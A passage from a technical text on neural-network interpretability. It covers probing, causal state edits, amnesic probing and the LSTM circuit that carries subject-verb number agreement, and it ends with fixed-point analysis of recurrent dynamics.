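- **Project.** The vectors for the numbers lie along a diagonal line in no obvious order. Multiplying them by $W_L$ or $W_R$ brings out an order, and it places left and right numbers along two nearly perpendicular lines. The matrix $W_M$ sends "plus" and "minus" in roughly opposite directions.
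- **Sum.** The network adds the three results and the constant $b$. The projected numbers are small compared with the shift from the operator, so the operator decides which of the two axes the sum ends up near.
- **Squash.** One coordinate of the sum is now far above 1 and the other is still between −1 and 1. The tanh pushes the large one down to about 1 and has much less effect on the small one. Every sum ends up on one line and every difference on another, and the position along the line is left to carry the value.

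The tree network has to use its own output as input, although phrases lie on different lines from single numbers. Hupkes and colleagues found that $W_L$ and $W_R$ map both to the same places, so the result of one bracket can stand in for a number in the next, in principle any number of times. In practice, the tree network's errors grew with tree depth, whichever way the tree branched, while the GRU had particular trouble with one direction of branching.

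This is a full processing claim because it traces the numbers from the weights through the operation and explains why the output is right. That was possible because the vectors had only two entries and the tree structure was given. For the GRU, which has neither, Hupkes and colleagues tested which values were present in its state after each symbol, and found the running total and the mode.

A comparable explanation of the GRU would have to show how "minus" changes the state so that the next number enters with the opposite sign, and how a closing bracket restores the earlier sign. The gates are an obvious place to look because they multiply one quantity by another. Hupkes and colleagues measured how often each gate was almost fully open or shut, and found a few units whose update gate kept the old value much of the time, like a memory. They left open what the gates contribute to the arithmetic.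 They considered training probes on the gates, but noted that a gate's value takes effect only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function, whereas the hidden state feeds straight into a linear output layer. A probe for gates would therefore probably have to be more complex, and might compute features that the network itself never uses.

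## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe of hidden states, like a probe of gates, might compute features the network never uses. A network **uses** an encoded value if changing that value in its state changes its later behaviour in the way we would predict from that value.

Suppose an LSTM has just read "boy" in "the boy near the cars greets", and we edit its state so that it encodes a plural subject and is otherwise unchanged. After "cars", we measure the margin

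$$D = \log p(\text{greets}) - \log p(\text{greet})$$

If the network uses the encoded number, the edit should turn $D$ from positive to negative. A general loss of accuracy would not be evidence that the network uses it, since almost any damage to the state lowers accuracy.

In a recurrent network, the edit's effect also has to last through the words between the edit and the prediction being tested. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets this condition for recurrent networks that simulate an environment. A single edit must change the immediate readout and also start the intended later trajectory, and its effect must differ from that of a random edit or one aimed at the wrong target.

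A probe can succeed on a value that the network doesn't use. Suppose two units both hold +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the readout and all the gates have a weight of zero on the second unit. A probe on the second unit is right every time, but changing that unit changes nothing else.

### Properties the task does not need

Training can produce information that a network encodes but doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some of the networks were LSTMs that read each sentence in both directions and turned it into a vector. For one training set, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help distinguish the answers, and the network didn't need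 to encode it. They made two more sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and compared each network with one trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

The probe accuracies below, in per cent, are for vectors taken from the LSTM's last state. Guessing gives 50.

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
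| Tense of the main verb | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Number of the subject | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Number of the object | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The probe can't have achieved these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test sentences did not occur in its training sentences. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the scores fell to between 61% and 70%, but whether the property had varied in the network's training data still made almost no difference.

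The researchers sorted the sentences with an automatic parser whose labels agreed with the standard ones only 88 or 89% of the time, so the property meant to be constant probably varied a little. A second experiment, with artificial strings, does not have this problem. An LSTM had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings, regardless of the answer, and a probe could still identify the strings that contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information and did the task just as well, which suggests that networks encode it partly because they have spare capacity.

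Linzen and Baroni describe a similar case, in which networks learned to turn statements into questions. Some moved the auxiliary of the main verb to the front, which is correct, and others moved the first auxiliary in the sentence. Probes could decode both auxiliaries with high accuracy, whichever one the network moved.

### Number in ten parts of an LSTM

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) combined probing with an intervention on Gulordava and colleagues' English language model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. At each word, they saved the vectors for the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates in each layer. They trained one probe for each of these ten components to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural, using sentences with five words between subject and verb.

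They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the right verb form and on sentences where it preferred the wrong one. These are the average accuracies across all words, in per cent:

| Component | First layer, right / wrong verb | Second layer, right / wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74 / 57 | 90 / 62 |
| Cell state | 76 / 58 | 91 / 65 |
| Forget gate | 69 / 55 | 86 / 61 |
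| Input gate | 68 / 56 | 86 / 60 |
| Output gate | 69 / 56 | 87 / 60 |

Number is easier to decode from the second layer, and easiest from its cell and hidden states. The gap between the two kinds of sentence shows only that the decoded value correlates with the network's behaviour. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the verb scores are weighted sums of the second layer's hidden state just before the verb.

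These probes had to work at every word. To find out whether the code for number changes over the sentence, Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others. In these sentences, a distractor was the third word after the subject and the verb was the sixth.

When the LSTM predicted the correct verb form, probes trained on the second layer's cell state showed that number was encoded in two ways. A probe trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, and one trained at the verb did poorly at earlier ones. The probes for the words in between worked well on one another's states, with only slightly lower accuracy at the distractor. The LSTM therefore seems to encode number in one form at the subject and convert it almost immediately to a more stable form, which it keeps until the verb.

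When the LSTM got the verb wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and at the next word, before any distractor. After the distractor, their accuracy fell below chance. If a two-way probe is reliably below 50%, the states still contain information about number, but with the wrong sign. This conflicts with Giulianelli and colleagues' conclusion that the states no longer contained the number. Instead, the states resemble those from a sentence with the opposite number, as they would if the distractor had overwritten the subject, which is what happens in the hand-built cell B.

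### A nudge at the subject

If many errors begin with a badly written value at the subject, correcting that value should prevent some of them. Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the LSTM right after the subject and applied the probes to the hidden and cell states of both layers. They then moved each of these vectors a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \nabla_h L(g(h), z), \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

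Here $g(h)$ is the probe's prediction, $z$ is the correct grammatical number and $L$ is the error. For a logistic probe with weights $w$, and with $z$ coded as 0 or 1, the step is $\eta\,(z - g(h))\,w$. A state that the probe classifies correctly and confidently barely moves, while one that it classifies confidently but wrongly moves by nearly half of $w$. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence without further intervention.

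In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited model gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). After the edit, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69. The edit barely affected "in" and "2003", whose log-probabilities changed by less than 0.03.

On the test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense ones. There are only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain amounts to three more correct, from 32 to 35. The nonsense sentences are better evidence because there are 369 of them, and the number correct rose from 261 to 279.

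Giulianelli and colleagues did not report a control with random directions. Their edit raised accuracy, which a random edit is unlikely to do because it should spoil about as many close decisions as it corrects. The missing control would be a serious gap if the edit had lowered accuracy, since many kinds of damage do that. They also pushed only towards the correct number. If the network uses this information, a push the other way should produce the wrong verb form, but they did not test this. Still, an edit at the subject changed a choice made several words later in the predicted direction, and Linzen and Baroni wrote in 2020 that very few probing studies offered evidence this compelling.

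### Removing a property

Another way to test for use is to remove a property from the state and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed from every state the directions the probe relied on. For a single direction $w$, the new state is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

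which has no component along $w$, so that probe can no longer read anything from it. A new probe may find the property in other directions, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

Removing that many directions would harm almost any network, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, in per cent, after each kind of removal from its final layer. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

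| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

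A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, well above the 59% for guessing, but removing this information from BERT's final layer does not lower its accuracy at predicting words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did lower accuracy, so BERT may no longer use the information by the last layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered accuracy, although six data points are too few to establish much.

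The kinds of errors are more informative than the overall drop in accuracy. With the words hidden, removing information about coarse parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict nouns and verbs where function words belonged, in one sentence replacing "and" with "rotate". One would expect such errors from a model without information about which kind of word belongs in each position.

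The top row of the table is much weaker evidence. BERT's states have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and the random removal is nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with the original method and two more precise ones. Mean projection removes one direction per label, given by the difference between the average state for that label and the average for the rest. The other method, from *LEACE* (2023), provably removes all linear information about a property. Word accuracies after removing the property and after a random removal of the same size were as follows:

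| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the damage was not evidence that BERT used those two. With the newer methods, random removal has almost no effect, but targeted removal still lowers performance. BERT therefore uses these properties, but removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the first study.

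The layer where a model appears to use a property also depends on the method used to remove that property. In *LEACE*'s experiments, removing part of speech had its largest effect at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with the precise one.

Removal is also limited as a test of use because all these methods remove only linear information, and a later layer may rebuild the property from the nonlinear traces that remain. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found a property easier to decode in later layers than in the layer they had removed it from. A recurrent network could likewise restore the property when it processes the next word. If removal doesn't change the network's behavior, this is therefore weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the property, unless a probe confirms that the property stays gone.

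### Probe scores and grammar across models

Models whose syntax is easier to decode might still be better at grammar, even if a probe's score is weak evidence that any one model uses what the probe finds. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training three kinds of syntax probe on each of 32 open-weight transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. Two kinds learned to transform the model's states so that the distance between two words matched their distance in the sentence's syntax tree. The third identified the word that each word depends on. Each probe's score was the share of the tree's links it recovered.

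Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. They then tried to predict each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe scores with a linear regression.

The best of the three probes explained about 5% of the variation between models, and its effect was not statistically significant ($p = 0.117$). For subject-verb agreement, the same probe explained less than 1%, and the slope was slightly negative. The link was significant for only one of BLiMP's 13 groups of phenomena, the agreement of words like "herself" with what they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe trained on word meanings with no syntactic content also predicted one of the groups.

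They also looked at single sentences from four difficult sets, two of them on subject-verb agreement. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe had recovered the relevant link, such as the one from subject to verb, and whether the model had passed the pair. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. If a probe finds the link in half the sentences, two unrelated outcomes would match 50% of the time.

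This study did not edit any states, so it cannot show that a model doesn't use its syntactic information. A model might make good use of a structure that the probe reads poorly, or ignore one that the probe reads well. The overall BLiMP scores also varied too little to give the probe scores much to predict, and none of the 32 models was recurrent. Still, the results undermine treating a high syntax probe score as a sign of grammatical ability.

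### States the network never visits

Editing a network's state is a direct test of whether the network uses what a probe finds, but the edited state may be one that no sentence would produce. In an LSTM, for example, $h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$, so each entry of $h_t$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $c_t$ and is never larger in size. Giulianelli and colleagues edited $h_t$ and $c_t$ separately, and nothing in their method preserves this relation.

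An unnatural state can produce the expected answer by an unnatural route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small example. A state with four entries feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

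The network's answer is A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. The edit shifts each B state by $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, the average A state minus the average B state.

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
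| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so through $u_3$, which is inactive for every natural state, while the second does so through $u_1$, which also produces A for a natural A state. Someone who saw only the answers would count both edits as successes, but the first provides no evidence about how the network normally arrives at A.

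Grant and colleagues showed that three common kinds of intervention push the states of real models away from their natural range, but they argue that this is often harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps the unnatural part $v$ of an edit to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and the computation continues as if that part were absent. How much an unnatural state matters also depends on the claim. An edit can show that the verb form can be controlled even if it works through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, but a claim about how the network normally picks the verb requires an edit that works through the normal mechanism.

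Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often successful edits rely on abnormal activity. They tested four transformers on tasks that included agreement across a distractor, as in "The keys near the cabinet". After an edit, they forced the units in later layers back into the range those units show in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the preference for that answer then collapsed, it had depended on abnormal activity. This happened in at most 0.8% of successful edits when standard interventions were used on unmodified models.

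To check the test, Liu and Chen modified the models by adding hidden pathways that stay inactive on every ordinary test sentence. The test caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-route successes when the pathway drove individual units outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore evidence against the first kind of pathway, but provides very little evidence about the second.

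Checking that an edited state is close to natural ones doesn't help much. On several tasks, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural states than edits that succeeded normally.

How a researcher chooses the edit also matters. Liu and Chen also trained a direction to produce the desired answer. On a task with gendered pronouns, 81 to 100% of this method's successes ran mainly through planted pathways when those pathways drove single units out of range, because training finds whichever route is easiest. Giulianelli and colleagues took their direction from a probe trained on natural states to predict number, and never optimised it to change the verb. Their step was also small. Both facts make a hidden pathway in their LSTM less likely to explain their result, though they don't rule one out.

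### What a successful edit leaves open

Even if the objection fails and the LSTM does use the number it encodes at the subject, we still don't know how that number gets to the verb. Suppose we changed the stored value from +1 to −1 right after "boy" in the three hand-built cells. A and C would both switch to "greet", so we couldn't distinguish them with this edit, just as we can't with ablation. Only B would be unaffected, because "cars" overwrites the value anyway.

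In a trained LSTM there are also several possible routes. If an edit adds $\delta$ to one entry of the cell state at the subject, position $s$, then the part that simply stays in that cell until position $T$ is

$$\delta \prod_{t=s+1}^{T} f_t$$

where $f_t$ is the forget gate of that cell at word $t$. With a gate of 0.99 at each of five words, 95% of the edit remains, and with a gate of 0.5 only 3% does. But the edit also changes the hidden state, which feeds into the gates and candidates at the next word, so the network could copy the value into other cells, or write it afresh at each step. It could also pass it from the first layer to the second.

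Giulianelli and colleagues edited four vectors at once, a total of 2,600 values, so their result doesn't show which of them mattered. Probes on the edited components stayed more accurate at later words, and in some cases the improvement grew. Probes on the gates also improved, although the edit did not change the gates directly. The gates might be helping to preserve the subject's grammatical number, or they might only be reacting to a hidden state that contains it. The change in how the network encodes number after the subject also needs an explanation, since some set of weights must convert the early form into the steadier one.

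To distinguish between these routes, a researcher has to examine parts smaller than whole vectors and the weights that connect them. Lakretz and colleagues did this in the same LSTM, starting by ablating one unit at a time.

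## How an LSTM carries grammatical number from subject to verb

Lakretz and colleagues analyzed the English language model of Gulordava and colleagues. They number its units 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second. They reasoned that to get agreement right over a distance, the network has to store the subject's grammatical number and track whether the subject's verb is still to come. They tested the network on sentences built from templates, from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy", which let them change the number of one noun at a time.

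### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and ran all the tests for each. Only ablating unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the difficult sentences, those with a distractor noun or a name between subject and verb. In the table, accuracies are in per cent and a dash marks a fall of less than ten points.

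| Sentence beginning and correct verb | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |

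Removing unit 776 seriously harms number agreement only when the subject is plural, and removing unit 988 does so only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the plural and singular units. Removing either has little effect when the verb directly follows the subject or when only "probably" or "most probably" separates them, but both units matter when the longer phrase "openly and deliberately" comes between them.

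On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Tests on these sentences alone would have missed 988, the singular unit.

### What the gates do

Ablation shows that the network depends on these two units, but a unit can be necessary without storing anything. Lakretz and colleagues therefore worked out what the gates of a number-storing cell must do at each word, and compared this with recordings from the two units. The steps for unit 988 in "the boy near the cars greets" are as follows.

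- **Write.** At "boy", the forget gate drops and clears the old content. The input gate opens and the candidate enters the cell. With a plural subject, the input gate stays shut.
- **Hold.** Through "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0.
- **Release.** After "cars", the output gate lets the stored value into the hidden state, where the readout uses it to score the verb.

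Unit 776 followed this plan for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones, except that the input gate stayed slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "school boys", where the second noun determines the number.

Unit 988 stores "singular" as a negative value, which is below −1 in the cell just before the verb. Its readout weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the product of value and weight is positive and raises the score of "greets".

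We now know where the LSTM stores grammatical number and how it gets in and out, but not yet what controls the gates. The hand-built cells A and C differed in that control. A held its value while a phrase was open, whereas C held its value for a fixed count of words.

### A unit that follows the open dependency

Lakretz and colleagues looked for the controlling signal among units that carry information about sentence structure. They measured syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". To prevent a probe from predicting depth from word position alone, they sampled words evenly across all combinations of position (7th to 12th word) and depth (3 to 8).

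A linear regression on the hidden state predicted depth in held-out data with $R^2 = 0.85$. A few units had exceptionally large weights in the regression. Removing all of them at once lowered accuracy on agreement across a distractor more than removing random sets of the same size did. The difference was clear in four tests and marginal in a fifth ($p = 0.052$).

Most of these units had no interpretable pattern. Unit 1150 was an exception. Its activity is positive from the subject to the main verb and then drops abruptly, whether the words in between are two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause with its own verb. It also stays on across a longer stretch with two nouns and two verbs, whereas a timer like cell C's would switch off after the same number of words every time.

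### From unit 1150 to the gates

The last step was to read the weights. Write $j$ for either number unit. Its forget and input gates at word $t$ are

$$f_{j,t} = \sigma(u^f_j\, h_{1150,\,t-1} + r^f_{j,t}), \qquad i_{j,t} = \sigma(u^i_j\, h_{1150,\,t-1} + r^i_{j,t})$$

where each $u$ is the weight from unit 1150 to that gate and each $r$ collects everything else, including the current word. Lakretz and colleagues compared the weights from 1150 with the other recurrent weights into the same gates, after scaling each by the largest activity of the unit it comes from. The table gives the results as z-scores, the distance from the average in standard deviations.

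| Number unit | Weight to forget gate | Weight to input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | +11.2 | −7.2 |

While the subject is waiting for its verb, $h_{1150}$ is positive. A positive weight then pushes the forget gate towards 1, and a negative weight pushes the input gate towards 0. Take some made-up numbers: the push is +4 on one gate and −4 on the other, everything else cancels out, the cell holds −1.2, and the candidate at "cars" is +1. The gates come to about 0.98 and 0.02, and the update gives

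$$c_t = 0.98 \times (-1.2) + 0.02 \times 1 \approx -1.16$$

The old value barely changes. At the end of the dependency, $h_{1150}$ turns negative, which reverses its effect on both gates. The same candidate would now give $0.02 \times (-1.2) + 0.98 \times 1 \approx 0.96$, so the new value replaces the old one.

The two number units are also connected to each other, with positive weights to both gates. Because the units store their values as negative numbers, an active unit pushes both of the other unit's gates towards zero, so the other unit neither keeps its content nor takes in anything new.

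This is a claim about processing because it names the operation that protects the number and the connection that controls that operation. The causal evidence for that connection is weaker than the weights suggest. Lakretz and colleagues did not report cutting the connection, or changing unit 1150 alone and measuring the effect on the gates. They did ablate units one at a time, but removing 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, as removing 776 or 988 did. The other inputs to the gates must therefore be enough to hold the number in many sentences.

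### The short-range system

The network still handled the easy sentences after every single-cell ablation, so it must also store number somewhere else. To find where, Lakretz and colleagues left out cells 776 and 988 and trained a linear probe on the remaining cells at the subject. They then tested it at later words in sentences with a distractor, scoring it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and fell to 0 at the distractor, because the remaining cells had switched to the number of the latest noun, like the hand-built cell B.

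They identified ten such short-range units in the second layer, each with clearly different readout weights to singular and plural verbs. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

After "the boy near the cars", unit 988 raises the score of "greets" while the short-range units raise the score of "greet". The network chooses the wrong verb when the short-range units have the stronger effect. Lakretz and colleagues observed informally that the two long-range units nearly always stored the subject's number correctly, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspected that interference from the short-range units caused these errors, but did not test this.

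Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, examined the interference in the same network. They measured how much a noun's number influences the difference between the two verb scores, and used the chain rule to split that influence among all the routes through the gates and cells. The strongest route from the subject, which runs mainly through units 776 and 988, enters the second layer's cell through the candidate and stays there until the verb.

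The distractor affects the prediction through a similar pathway but in the opposite direction, without weakening the subject's own contribution. When Lu and colleagues fixed the candidates at the distractor to their average values, so that it could add almost no specific information, accuracy rose from 74% to 94% for singular subjects and from 80% to 92% for plural ones. Some of the distractor's influence passed through units 776 and 988, so their input gates can't be completely shut, and the short-range units are probably not the only source of errors.

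### Two subjects and one store

Because of this circuit, the network should get "are" right but "holds" wrong in a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", even though "man" is much closer to its verb than "keys" is. When "man" arrives, the long-range units are already storing the plural number of "keys", which they keep until "are". The short-range units must therefore store the number of "man", and "cabinets" overwrites it.

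*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Italian LSTMs. When one dependency followed the other, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the models made almost no errors. Their most important number unit returned to about zero after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. When one dependency sat inside the other, the same unit held the outer subject's number throughout, and accuracy on the outer verb stayed well above chance. Accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance when the two subjects differed in number and a phrase separated the inner subject from its verb. Without that phrase, it stayed above chance because the short-range units could carry the inner subject's number.

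If the network had stored no number, it would guess, so accuracy below chance needs another explanation. An English experiment in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) suggests one. The LSTM fell below chance on the inner verb in exactly two conditions, those where the outer subject and the last noun both differ in number from the inner subject. In the example above, the long-range units store a plural from "keys" and the short-range units store a plural from "cabinets", so both favor "hold" over the correct "holds".

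For the human comparison, 61 Italian-speaking students read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a violation. They missed more agreement errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, as the models did. Unlike the models, they stayed above chance on the long inner dependency, though only just ($p = 0.028$), and lengthening it did not significantly worsen the effect of mismatched subjects.

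The comparison is loose because the students judged a verb they had seen, while the models predicted one that had not yet appeared. The students also had practice trials and feedback after every sentence. Millière reports Lampinen's finding that people seem to perform near chance the first few times they meet the hardest structures, even after training.

Transformers can fail on nested sentences in the same way as the LSTM, which weakens the LSTM's failure as evidence for the circuit. In the English experiment, four GPT-2 models were close to perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb. With three extra words between them, the models fell below chance in the "keys… man… cabinets" condition, even though a transformer can attend to "man" directly and has no single store for "keys" to fill.

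Larger models later did much better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large transformer outperformed people on almost all nested structures when first given a few example sentences. Understanding such sentences is harder than getting agreement right, and *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found that six recent models answered questions about them less accurately as the nesting deepened.

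### How much rests on single units

Lakretz and colleagues noted in the 2019 study that their key findings held for other random seeds and settings, but gave no figures. The Italian study gives figures for 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important unit showed the same pattern of writing and holding. In seven of those 19, that unit stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, so training does not always produce a separate unit for each.

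Removing a single unit never reduced an Italian model to chance. For plural subjects with a singular distractor, average accuracy fell to chance after the loss of two units, and every model reached chance after losing fewer than four. Removing more units lowered the average to about 10%, so the damaged models nearly always chose the singular. The replicated result is that a few units store number. The researchers found that a similarly small group stores grammatical gender.

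The preference for the singular complicates the name "singular unit". Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split the English LSTM's activity into the part that comes from the subject and the part from the constant terms, or biases, in its gates and candidates. From the biases alone, the model chose the singular verb in 98.8% of "boy near the cars" sentences and in all "boys near the car" sentences. The model therefore defaults to the singular and needs evidence from the subject to choose the plural. Frequency doesn't explain this default, since the plural verb forms were more than five times as common in the training text.

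If some of this default passes through unit 988, setting the unit to zero removes the default along with the subject's number. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for units 776 and 988. In their analysis, both units influence the verb whether the subject is singular or plural, even when the verb immediately follows the subject. Their result for short sentences doesn't contradict the ablations, because a unit can contribute to a score and still be dispensable when other units carry the same information.

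Removing units one at a time can also miss groups that work together. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used an optimiser to choose which units of the English LSTM to change, and to what values, so that the verb preference flipped and other predictions changed little. Changing an average of 3.3 units flipped the preference in 99.3% of cases. Over 25 runs, the optimiser chose unit 776 every time and unit 988 in 44% of runs. It also chose four units that the ablations had not picked out, two of them in every run. By the numbering used here, these four are in the first layer, so they may help to pass the number up to the second. But an optimiser can also find routes that the network doesn't normally use, so the four units are only candidates for that role.

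Work on current transformers looks at much larger sets of units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with up to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units (roughly 700 to 1,300 per model) whose activity differed most between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Removing these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but model averages ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points. The units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more with those for other kinds of agreement, such as "these books", than with those for unrelated phenomena. The study did not find a pair of units that a whole behaviour depends on, but it was not looking for the smallest set that matters.

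### What controls unit 1150

The account of the English LSTM explains how the network retains the subject's number, given a signal that the subject's verb has not yet appeared, but it does not explain where that signal comes from. In "the boy that likes the cars greets", unit 1150 has to stay on at "likes" and switch off after "greets". To do this, the network must distinguish the two verbs, which is most of the syntactic problem.

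Linzen and Baroni describe the number units as linked to a distributed circuit that records sentence structure. The published weights support a narrower claim, since unit 1150 was the only syntax unit clearly connected to the number units, 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues did not look for syntax units in the Italian models, but inferred from the models' success that similar ones must exist.

Unit 1150 is an LSTM cell with three gates and a candidate, each of which takes input from all 650 units in its own layer and all 650 in the layer below. Tracing the unit's signal back one connection at a time soon involves most of the network, so the next step is to study how the whole state changes from word to word.

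## The state update as a dynamical system

Some researchers study the hidden state as a whole by treating it as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The state update is then a dynamical system, a rule that moves the point at every word. The point traces a path as the network reads a sentence, and researchers can study where the path settles and how each word deflects it.

### Fixed points and slow points

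A nonlinear update has no short description that holds everywhere, but near some states a linear one works well. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, gave a method for finding these states. Hold the input constant at some value $x^*$ and search for a hidden state that the update leaves where it is. For a network that reads word by word, this means minimising

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert F(h, x^*) - h \rVert^2$$

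which is half the squared distance the state moves in one update. If $q$ is zero, $h$ is a fixed point.

The search starts from a state that the network visited during its task, adjusts it to reduce $q$, and repeats this from many other starting states. Running the network on a constant input is simpler but finds only stable fixed points, to which nearby states return. The search also finds saddle points, which attract nearby states along most directions and repel them along a few.

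In one of Sussillo and Barak's examples, a network of 1,000 units received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 from three inputs. It had to remember the sign of each input's latest pulse and show it on a matching output. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of signs, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To see whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. The state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other memory. Training produced this arrangement without anyone designing it.

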